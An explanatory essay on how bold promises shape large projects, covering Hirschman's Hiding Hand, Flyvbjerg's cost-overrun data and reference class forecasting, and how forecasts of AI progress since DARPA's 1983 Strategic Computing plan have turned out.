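Sociologists who study expectations in science focus more on what a promise leads people to do than on whether it is sincere. In the 1990s the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once enough people accept that a technology is coming, funders set up programmes for it and researchers shape their proposals to fit. A government that stays out then has to explain why it is willing to fall behind. Japan's announcement had roughly this effect in Washington, and fear of falling behind the United States had a similar effect in Brussels.

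Some promises come true partly because people believe them. Suppose a shared brain atlas is worth a laboratory's effort only if at least 20 laboratories contribute. Each of 50 laboratories will stay out if it expects only five to join, but all of them will join, and the atlas will succeed, if a bold announcement convinces them that 40 will take part. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, came true partly because chip companies and their suppliers used it to plan their investments.

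But belief only helps with things that depend on what people do, and it can't change how much detail a model neuron needs. Strategic Computing brought money and talented people to both parallel computers and expert systems, but only the parallel computers came close to what DARPA had hoped for.

Bold promises can also mislead decision-makers more than researchers. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear missile guidance, suggested that confidence in a technology is highest among people who are committed to it but do not produce the knowledge behind it. Researchers are less confident because they see the problems every day, and outsiders because they have no loyalty to the project. Kelly and the vision researchers fit this pattern well.

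When a promise fails, it also harms people who never made it. Suppose applicants usually promise ten results and deliver five, so an experienced funder halves every promise. An honest applicant who expects five results, and says so, gets credit for two and a half. After a few rounds, honest applicants have to exaggerate or stop applying.

Bold promises can also drive away the support they first attracted, as the threatened boycott of the Human Brain Project showed. They can do harm even before their deadlines, as when DARPA's vehicle demonstrations took time away from research.

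### Is it sometimes better not to know?

The economist Albert Hirschman defended planners' ignorance of the difficulties ahead. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he described a paper mill in East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) that relied on nearby bamboo forests. Soon after the mill opened, 85% of its bamboo supply flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from other regions, used timber and looked for faster-growing species. The mill survived and employed thousands of people. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have built it if they had known the bamboo would die.

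He called this the principle of the Hiding Hand. Planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve problems, and the two errors can cancel out. Suppose planners rate a project's difficulty at 50 and their ability to cope at 60, so they begin. The real figures are 100 and 110, so they succeed. If they had known only the real difficulty, they would not have started. Hirschman expected planners to need the Hiding Hand less as they gained experience and learned which risks they could manage.

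Politicians sometimes make a cruder version of the argument. In 2013, when a San Francisco transport terminal was about $300 million over budget, the former mayor Willie Brown wrote that the first budget for such a project is only a down payment, and that voters would never approve anything if they knew the real cost. He advised planners to "start digging". Flyvbjerg treats this as the essence of Hirschman's principle, but Hirschman's planners do not know the true cost, whereas Brown wrote that "we" always knew the estimate was too low. Brown was describing strategic misrepresentation, which Hirschman's argument about useful ignorance does not excuse.

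In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg tested the principle on 2,062 projects of eight types in 104 countries. If Hirschman was right, costs should usually exceed their estimates, but benefits should exceed theirs by even more. On average, this was not true of any of the eight types. Railways cost 40% more than estimated and carried 34% fewer passengers than expected. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this more common pattern the "malevolent" hiding hand, because it hides low benefits as well as high costs.

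Flyvbjerg also criticised how Hirschman gathered his evidence. Hirschman studied only eleven projects, and he admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes. His biographer, Jeremy Adelman, found in Hirschman's field notes that many of the managers Hirschman interviewed thought their projects had failed.

Hirschman's defenders reply that Flyvbjerg tested something Hirschman never claimed. Adelman argued that the Hiding Hand was a principle, not a theory, and that Hirschman knew it did not apply in many cases. Sunstein, despite his work with Flyvbjerg, called the Hiding Hand a story about a mechanism, "not a testable hypothesis". Lavagnon Ika, who studies project management, accused Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man. Flyvbjerg answers that Hirschman made a testable claim when he wrote that people "typically" behave in this way.

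Flyvbjerg is right about that, and his data are good evidence that the Hiding Hand is not typical. But they do not show that most of the projects were mistakes. If a railway has the average overrun and shortfall, its benefits still equal its actual cost when planners forecast benefits of 2.1 times the cost (1.40 ÷ 0.66). If they forecast three times the cost, the benefits are about 1.4 times the actual cost. Flyvbjerg also had to measure benefits by use in the first year, because data for a project's whole life are rarely available. That measure would miss much of what Hirschman had in mind, such as uses people discover decades later.

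Hirschman might have seen his principle at work in the Human Brain Project, whose scientists failed to simulate a brain but built an atlas that others use. But the scientists switched to an easier goal, whereas the paper mill's managers overcame their obstacle. Many of the critics would have been happy to fund an atlas from the start, so nobody had to underestimate the difficulties for it to be built.

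ITER is closer to Hirschman's example. The United States had already left once because of the price, so the members might well have refused to sign in 2006 if they had known the real cost and date. Engineers have since found ways to repair misshapen steel and cracked pipes, problems nobody had planned for. Whether the members were lucky not to know depends on how well the reactor performs when it burns deuterium and tritium, which it is not due to do until 2039.

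## How often do large projects miss their targets, and can forecasts be corrected?

Judging whether Strategic Computing, ITER and the Human Brain Project were unusual requires a large collection of projects that were not chosen because they went wrong. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have spent more than twenty years building one, which now covers over 16,000 projects, from bridges to Olympic Games.

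### The largest collection of projects

For *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou took written records of projects' estimated and final costs from owners' accounts, auditors' reports, official documents and academic studies. They rejected figures from newspapers and interviews. They could compare costs on the same terms for 11,011 projects of 23 types. For each project, they removed the effect of inflation and divided the final cost by the estimate at the time of the final decision to invest.

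Summarising their 2023 book for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner reported that about 48% of projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and delivered the expected benefits. The 2026 cost figures are similar, with 5,596 of the 11,011 projects (51%) exceeding their estimates.

If each of the three forecasts had even odds of coming true, independently of the others, 12.5% of projects would meet all three. The real share is 25 times smaller. Budgets did about as well as a coin toss, but only about 18% of the projects that kept to their budgets were also on time. (The count is strict, so a railway that opens a week late is a failure.)

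Missed targets are so common that three failures prove little. Three projects picked at random from this population would have a 77% chance (0.915³) of all missing their budget, their schedule or both. ITER is unusual in how late it is.

Overruns differ greatly between types of project. These are eleven of the 23:

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | More than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
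| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* reports that 61% of solar power projects and 3% of nuclear power projects cost no more than planned. It has no category for research programmes, which is a serious gap in judging Strategic Computing or the Human Brain Project.

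### Why the average misleads

IT projects overrun their budgets by more than aerospace projects on average, but far fewer of them overrun by more than 50%. This is possible because most IT projects stay fairly close to budget while a few cost many times what was expected. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 IT projects and found an average overrun of 27%. One in six overran by 200% on average, so the other five-sixths must have averaged about 8% under budget.

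A distribution has a fat tail if extreme cases are common enough to dominate the average. Human height does not have one, because nobody is ten times as tall as anybody's neighbour and a single person hardly affects the average of a thousand. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues describe large overruns with a formula called a Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

X is the final cost divided by the estimate, m is the point where the tail begins, and α measures how quickly large overruns become rare. With an α of 2.63, projects that exceed four times their estimate are about a sixth as common as those that exceed twice their estimate. With an α of 1, they are half as common.

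If α is 1 or less, the average cost never settles, however many projects one collects. Suppose 1,000 projects are in the tail and α is exactly 1. Then 500 cost more than 2m, 250 more than 4m and 125 more than 8m. Each step up has half as many projects, but they cost twice as much, so every step adds the same amount to the total, and there is always another step.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) found that IT was the only one of the 23 project types with an α this low. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) had already concluded that the average IT overrun cannot be calculated. The 73% in the table is therefore only the average of the projects collected so far. It was 27% in the smaller sample of 2011, and a few new disasters could raise it again. The formula gives an infinite average, although no real project costs an infinite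 amount, because its owner runs out of money or gives up first. Even so, an IT planner who allows for the average overrun may still go far over budget.

Large dams are a milder case. *Big is Fragile* (2016) reports a median cost overrun of 27% across 245 dams. The average was 96% because some dams had very large overruns. One in ten cost more than three times its estimate. The median doesn't reflect these cases, which can ruin a small country's finances.

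### The dispute over the sample and the starting point

The best-known critics of these figures are the construction researcher Peter Love and his co-authors. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked Flyvbjerg's 2002 study of 258 transport projects, from which the database grew. They argued that the sample did not represent transport projects in general, and that Flyvbjerg exaggerated overruns by measuring them from the budget at the decision to build. They preferred to measure from the budget when the construction contract was signed.

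The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on which estimate it is measured from. Suppose a parliament approves a railway at €100 million, engineers finish the design, the government signs a contract for €130 million, and the final cost is €143 million. The overrun is 43% measured from the approved cost but only 10% measured from the contract.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right starting point depends on the question. The contract is suitable for judging the builder, but they wanted to know whether politicians had good information when they said yes. For judging promises, Flyvbjerg's starting point is clearly the better one, because a promise has done its work by the time anyone signs a contract. (For an update of the British government's guidance, researchers avoided the choice by measuring from several stages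 of approval, according to the UK government's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*.)

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors pointed out that they had themselves called the sample unrepresentative in 2002. They think it makes projects look better than they are, because organisations that keep and share good records are probably better managed than most. That is plausible, but the sample may also be biased in the other direction, because some of the data come from auditors, who have more reason to investigate a project in trouble than one that is going well. Outsiders cannot easily check which bias is larger, because many owners supplied their figures in confidence.

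The two sides also disagree about how often costs exceed budgets. Flyvbjerg's 2002 study found overruns in 86% of transport projects, and he and his co-authors noted that Love had found them in 95% of a sample of 58 Australian projects, even when measured from the contract. But in *The cost performance of transportation projects* (2019), Love and colleagues examined about US$14 billion worth of transport projects in Hong Kong and found that only 47% deviated from the approved budget, some of them because the estimate was too high. That year Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport rested on flawed methods.

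Hong Kong may be better than most places at estimating costs. Still, its record and the 51% in the newest version of Flyvbjerg's own database are good reasons not to quote "nine out of ten" as a general rule. Love has not shown that large overruns are rare worldwide, and the choice of starting point can't explain differences as large as those between solar farms and nuclear power stations.

### From past overruns to a budget

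Reference class forecasting uses such records to set a budget. A planner chooses a class of similar finished projects, sorts them by overrun, and reads off how much to add to the new estimate for a chosen level of confidence. This addition is called an uplift.

Suppose a city estimates that a tram line will cost €200 million. Ten earlier tram lines, invented for this example, had these overruns in order of size:

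−5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 90%, 150%

Five of the ten overran by 20% or less, so a 20% uplift, to €240 million, gives the city about an even chance of staying within budget. Eight overran by 60% or less, so the city needs €320 million to be 80% confident of staying within budget. The ten overruns already include the cost of strikes and other surprises.

The right level of confidence depends on who is paying. A ministry that builds hundreds of roads can budget for the average overrun, since roads that cost less than budgeted help offset those that cost more. (For the ten tram lines, the average overrun is 40%, twice the uplift for even odds, because the few largest overruns raise it.) A city with one tram line has no other lines to offset an overrun and may prefer 80% confidence. Planners call the estimate with even odds the P50 and the one with 80% confidence the P80.

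*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives the uplifts, or percentage additions to estimated cost, that Flyvbjerg calculated for the British transport ministry. A road needed an uplift of 15% for a 50% chance of staying within budget and 45% for a 90% chance. A railway needed 40% and 68%. Dams need much more. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives an uplift of 104% for an 80% chance, so a dam estimated at €500 million would need a budget of just over €1 billion.

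Correcting a cost forecast lets a government decide earlier whether a project is still worth doing at the higher estimate, though it does not make the project cheaper.

### What happened where governments used it

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared a review of 50 public projects from before the change with 39 British transport projects from after it. The average cost overrun was 38% before the change and 5% after.

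Park credits reference class forecasting for the fall, but the fall is probably larger than the method's effect. The two groups contained different projects, and Park left out cancelled projects and cost increases before the design was complete. American transport agencies did not use the method, yet 68 of their projects from the same period overran by an average of only 7.7%. The Americans had an advantage, because they budgeted for a 70% chance of success and the British for 50%. When Park raised the British budgets to the same level, the British projects came in an average of 4.7% under budget.

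A better test is whether projects stayed within budget as often as planners said they would. In Britain 62% did, against a target of 50%, a difference that could be luck in a group of 39. In the United States 53% did, against a target of 70%. The British odds were evidently more accurate, though individual projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. An uplift corrects a general tendency to underestimate costs, but planners cannot use it to predict which railway will go far over budget.

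*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) ran a smaller test on 18 finished projects, calculating an uplift for each one from the other 17. The P50 uplift would have been enough for nine of the 18 (50%), and the P80 uplift for 14 (78%). This is encouraging, but all 18 were roadworks in one city, so the reference class was about as suitable as it could be.

Two British railways did much worse. The method was first used in 2004, for a tram line in Edinburgh that cost more than its P80 forecast. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that one in five projects should be expected to exceed a P80 forecast, and that the planners had later gone back to conventional estimates. Both points are fair, although a defender of the method could use the first to excuse almost any single failure.

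The British government also used the method to set the risk reserve for HS2, a high-speed railway whose northern leg it later cancelled. The Institution of Civil Engineers argues in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable?* that the mathematics was not at fault, and blames unclear goals, changing priorities and too little preparation. But priorities changed on earlier railways too, and a reference class is supposed to include the cost of such changes. So HS2 should count against the method, though it is only one case.

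Park also reviews objections from other researchers. One is that people tend to spend a reserve once they have it. Another is that planners may lower their initial estimates to offset the correction. If a planner wants to present a €100 million project and knows that the ministry will add 40%, an initial estimate of €71 million brings the total to about €100 million. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Park that the method could still work against deliberate distortion if independent agencies carried out the check. In 2006, however, Flyvbjerg had expected little from the method where politics was the main cause of bad forecasts.

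### Which class does a project belong to?

The result depends heavily on which reference class is chosen, and for a new kind of project that choice is partly a guess. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) advises against using the method for nuclear power stations with radically different designs. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes the same difficulty for fusion, since nobody has built a fleet of fusion plants that could serve as the class.

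Flyvbjerg thinks planners give up too easily on finding a class of comparable projects. For *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique their projects were on a scale of one to ten. Each extra point was associated with an overrun about five percentage points higher. The researchers checked the 59 projects that scored seven or more and found that every one had a precedent in the same organisation or industry. One manager gave a ten to the first Czech installation of a standard warehouse program that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 places.

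That is a good argument against careless claims that a project is unique, but a warehouse program is not much like a simulated brain. The same article describes a more relevant case. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to know how much the nuclear industry should save to dismantle its reactors and store the waste. No country had yet carried out such a programme. The official used Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, planning to raise them as better evidence came in.

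The 2026 data allow a rough check of that choice. Dismantling projects overran by 34% on average, close to the 36% for tunnels and 39% for railways, so transport was a good stand-in. But storage projects overran by 233%, and for them the minimum was far too low. (There were only 16 dismantling projects and 25 storage projects.)

Each of the three programmes fits at least two classes:

| Programme | Reference class | Forecast |
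|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | IT projects | 18% chance of going more than 50% over budget |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA's high-risk research | about 15% chance of success |
| ITER | Aerospace | final cost of €8 billion |
| ITER | Nuclear power | final cost of €11 billion |
| Human Brain Project | IT projects | 18% chance of going more than 50% over budget |
| Human Brain Project | Earlier attempts to simulate a whole nervous system | no convincing success to learn from |

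Strategic Computing looks fairly safe if classed as an IT project, but very unlikely to succeed if classed as DARPA research. If each of its three military applications had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 39%, and the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.3%. The data for the two classes also cover different outcomes. Flyvbjerg's database follows costs until a project goes into service, so it is of little use for estimating the chance that a project never works at all, which was the main risk in 1983.

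The ITER forecasts multiply the 2001 estimate of €5 billion by the average cost ratio of each class. Both would have been useful warnings, but they were too low, since the estimate had reached about €15 billion by 2012. One reason is that the 2001 figure was based on a rough design. Another may be that one-off scientific machines are riskier than power stations. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, although a single notorious telescope is not enough to base a forecast on.

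The Human Brain Project's two goals correspond to the two classes. The consortium had contracted to build computing platforms, which is IT work, and it built them. The other goal was Markram's simulated brain. Its closest precedent in 2013 was the roundworm, whose 302 neurons nobody could yet simulate convincingly, so a juror could have doubted that goal without consulting a database.

When plausible reference classes give such different forecasts, the gap shows how little anyone knows. A cautious funder could do as the Swedish official did and treat the milder forecast as a minimum. Dividing a project into parts may also help, as Flyvbjerg and his co-authors suggest. ITER's buildings, unlike its vacuum vessel, have many precedents. But adding up the forecasts for the parts leaves out the difficulty of making them work together.

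### Programmes that met their goals

Large scientific programmes sometimes finish early. The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. Its scientists announced completion in April 2003, about two and a half years ahead of schedule, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices.

The basic method was already 13 years old when the project began. Researchers copied the DNA, broke it into pieces, read about 500 letters at a time and used computers to match the overlaps. At the 1990 price of roughly $10 a letter, reading all three billion letters would have cost $30 billion, ten times the budget. Like DARPA, the founders were relying on an improvement that had not happened yet. By the end of the project, the price had fallen below ten cents a letter.

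The improvement came partly from repetition. Reading each letter of the genome ten times, in stretches of 500, takes 60 million readings, and a laboratory that finds a way to save money or time on one can use it on the rest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a similar pattern in manufacturing, where each doubling of total production typically cuts unit cost by 5% to 30%, and by about 20% for solar panels. ITER's vessel has only nine sectors, so production can double about three times. If each doubling cut the cost by 20%, the last sector would still cost about half as much as the first.

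The genome scientists also had a goal that anyone could measure them against. They aimed to cover at least 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome with no more than one error in 10,000 letters. About 8% of the whole genome, mostly repetitive stretches, remained unread until 2022. The project succeeded at sequencing, but the medical revolution that politicians and some scientists had promised came much more slowly.

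Apollo also had a measurable goal. In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back by the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. The programme cost about $25 billion, compared with an early official estimate of $20 billion. By the usual account, NASA's head, James Webb, had roughly doubled his engineers' figure before giving it to the White House. This crude uplift used no reference class, but it was nearly enough. Apollo had few repeatable units, but its engineers understood rockets and orbits, and Congress gave them a great deal of money.

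In May 2020, American officials set up Operation Warp Speed to have the first Covid-19 vaccine doses ready by January 2021. Many experts thought even 12 to 18 months was optimistic for a new vaccine, but regulators authorised two in December 2020. The manufacturing forecast was much less accurate. The programme had aimed for 300 million doses by January but had distributed about 50 million by the end of that month.

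The vaccine programme had an advantage over DARPA's plan because it did not need everything to work. It backed six vaccines, and one good one would have been a success. If each had an independent 40% chance, the chance of at least one success was 95%, whereas a plan that needed all six would have had a 0.4% chance. (They were not really independent, since all six targeted the same viral protein.) Researchers had also studied that protein in related viruses for years, and it was clear from the trials whether each vaccine worked.

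These three programmes are as unrepresentative as the three failures, because people remember them for succeeding. A known method and a measurable goal are not enough, since ITER has a clear target and physicists have run tokamaks for decades. The evidence for using repeatable units is broader. In the 2026 data, projects that Flyvbjerg and his co-authors class as fully modular (solar power, wind power, power lines and pipelines) overran by an average of 12%, compared with 54% for all the others.

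Even that comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers ranked the 23 types by overrun before deciding which to call modular, and then chose the four at the top. Pipelines make up 71% of the modular group, and IT makes up just over half of the other group. The researchers ask others to repeat the test with new data. But the explanation makes sense for solar farms and for the genome, because workers could find a mistake cheaply on an early unit and avoid it on thousands of later ones.

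## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out since 1983?

Researchers have reached several of the goals that DARPA set for the early 1990s, but 12 to 32 years late and mostly with software that learns from data rather than following hand-written rules. That history was a poor guide to the period after 2020, when AI began to pass difficult tests years before most experts expected.

### From desert races to driverless taxis

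In July 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon's Navlab group crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the 4,600 kilometres. The researchers operated the accelerator and brakes. The steering program followed any feature parallel to the road, such as lane markings or the dark stripe of oil that cars leave behind, so it could work on many more kinds of road surface than DARPA's vehicle near Denver.

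In 2000 Congress set a new goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015. The armed forces fell far short of it. To speed up the research, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest robot to cross part of the Mojave Desert. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a course of about 230 kilometres, and none finished. Carnegie Mellon's went furthest and got stuck after 12 kilometres. In October 2005, 23 vehicles attempted a course of 212 kilometres. Five finished, and 22 got further than the best vehicle of 2004. Someone who saw the best robot cover only 5% of the course in the first race could easily have thought success was decades away.

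Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Its lasers could measure the ground only about 25 metres ahead, too short a distance for driving fast. The software therefore sampled the colour of the ground that the lasers had found to be flat, then searched the camera image for the same colour further away. It kept relearning the colour as the light and the surface changed, which the vision software of the 1980s could not do.

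Twelve years after the programme's final deadline, Stanley drove four times as far as DARPA had promised in 1983, at about half the promised top speed. But it mostly followed dirt tracks, on a route that DARPA had supplied as a list of coordinates, and it did not have to scout for targets. Progress across open country was slower. In 2023, crewless vehicles in another DARPA programme, RACER, made runs of up to about 16 kilometres over rough ground in Texas, at up to about 48 kilometres an hour, still short of the 1983 goal of 50 kilometres at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

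City driving went much better. In DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, six of 11 vehicles completed a 97-kilometre course among other cars on a disused air base. Google hired several of the leading engineers from these races for the project that became Waymo, which opened driverless taxi rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 Waymo was making 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, and China's Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides in 2025, according to Virtual Uncle's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI.

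Branwen argues in *ARPA and SCI* that the vehicles of the 1980s led directly to the desert races, and that Waymo would not exist without the races. The races' link to Waymo is stronger than their link to the 1980s vehicles. Carnegie Mellon took part at every stage, but the programs that won the races drew little on those that Martin Marietta ran near Denver.

### Speech, conversation and the co-pilot

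DARPA's last speech target, set for 1992, was a system that could recognise sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, spoken by anyone, in moderate noise. In 1997 Dragon NaturallySpeaking let people dictate in continuous speech with a larger vocabulary, but it needed a quiet room and training on the user's voice. By 2008 anyone could search Google by voice on a mobile phone. If short searches count as sentences, the target was met about 16 years late.

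Most of that progress in speech recognition came from hidden Markov models, the method DARPA's researchers had favoured. From about 2012, companies replaced them with neural networks, programs that adjust millions of internal numbers until their outputs match the examples they learn from. Both methods learn from recordings, so speech recognition needed a smaller change of method than the other goals did.

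Speech recognition was harder in fighter cockpits. The Eurofighter Typhoon, which entered service in 2003, lets pilots control about two dozen non-critical functions by voice, but each pilot first has to record a sample of every command. DARPA's target for 1989 had been to recognize 200 words from any speaker.

Strategic Computing's 1990 target for natural language was an assistant that could discuss a plan with its user. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was the first widely used program that could do this on almost any subject. It was a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text.

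The pilot's associate is harder to date because DARPA meant it to advise a pilot, and researchers later automated the flying instead. In August 2020 a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, after practising in billions of them. In September 2023 similar software flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16.

| Goal of 1983 | Due | Closest later result | Delay | Method |
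|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross 50 km of open country | 1993 | Desert race, 2005 (route supplied) | 12 years or more | Laser maps and some learning |
| 10,000 words, any speaker | 1992 | Phone search, 2008 | about 16 years | Statistics learned from recordings |
| Assistant that discusses plans | 1990 | ChatGPT, 2022 | about 32 years | Neural network trained on text |
| Pilot's associate | 1993 | Practice dogfights, 2023 | 30 years or more | Neural network trained in simulators |

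The "closest later results" are matters of judgement, and stricter choices would give longer delays. But other choices would hardly change the last column, where expert systems don't appear.

### Always twenty years away

These four goals all came from one plan, so they are weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, and predictions that had already failed closely resembled those whose dates had not yet passed. If people always expect AI in 20 years, the expected date slips by a year every year, as ITER's starting date did.

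Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which became a popular reason to ignore AI researchers' forecasts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and the two researchers accepted the correction.

Another weakness of the database is that people who publish a predicted date are not typical of their field. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed computer scientists, including many who would never have announced a prediction. Most correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, while the bold public predictions of the same period failed. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the survey as a single prediction, which gave a few enthusiasts far more weight than the cautious majority.

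Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, studied whether forecasters should discount current predictions because AI had been over-hyped before. He thought the hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful expert systems. If he is right, Strategic Computing was part of a different period of enthusiasm from the one that produced the famous failed predictions of thinking machines. Discounting predictions because of either period would have made forecasts for the few years after 2016 worse.

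### What researchers expect when someone asks them

Surveys avoid some of the bias of public predictions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which the research group AI Impacts and its partners asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. The researchers expected AI to reach 20 of them by 2026. Their median estimate for writing high-school essays was 2026, but ChatGPT could do that by the end of 2022, earlier than they expected. They were too optimistic about laundry. They expected robots to fold it as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, and AI Impacts was still asking in late 2023 when that would happen.

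In 2019, another group surveyed 296 researchers, who gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The estimate in 2016 had been 25 years later, 2059.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

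| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The date by which surveyed researchers expected human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. Yet for the 32 individual tasks included in both, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Such small changes give little reason to expect human-level AI 13 years sooner, so the shift may partly reflect a change in mood.

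The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which success had a 50% chance, the typical answer was 17 years away, but when they named years and asked for the chance of success by then, the result was 34 years away. Asking about automating all "occupations" instead of all "tasks" moved the date from 2047 to 2116. Both differences are larger than the 13-year jump in the main estimate, so the surveys are much better evidence of which way opinion moved than of a particular date.

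### Contests that rewarded accuracy

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, sponsored a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests for AI programs. The contest paid for accuracy, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. One benchmark, MATH, consists of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best program at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much.

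Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast. The score rose by 43 percentage points in the contest's first year; the forecasters had expected 6. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where they predicted 57% and the result was 67.5%. They were nearly right about a benchmark for recognising actions in videos. On the fourth, which tests whether a program can recognise pictures altered to fool it, they expected 70% and the best program reached 67%.

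The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in AI or other subjects and superforecasters, who had predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with what happened. QuALITY, in the table, is a test of understanding long texts.

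| What AI achieved | Chance according to experts | Chance according to superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its actual score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these results an average chance of about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%. These four surprises are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all came from the same improvement in language models. Still, an event given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, and this forecast concerned something many AI researchers were working on.

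The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' median was 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

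Extending a trend is less straightforward for a benchmark, because the score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the odds of solving a problem grow by a factor of about 3.6 every year. A program that starts at 7% then scores 22% after one year, 50% after two, 78% after three and 93% after four. A straight line through the first two scores gives a forecast of 37% for the next year, which is too low. A line through the second and third gives 78%, which is right, and a line through the third and fourth gives 106%, which is too high. Forecasts of this kind are therefore likely to be too low for a new, hard test and too high for one that programs have nearly mastered.

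### How the newest forecasts have done

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* fits this pattern fairly well. The research group analysed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
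| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

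The respondents overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, the one with the highest starting score. They underestimated progress on two others and were almost exactly right about the remaining two. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of results could not show which group is right about the longer term.

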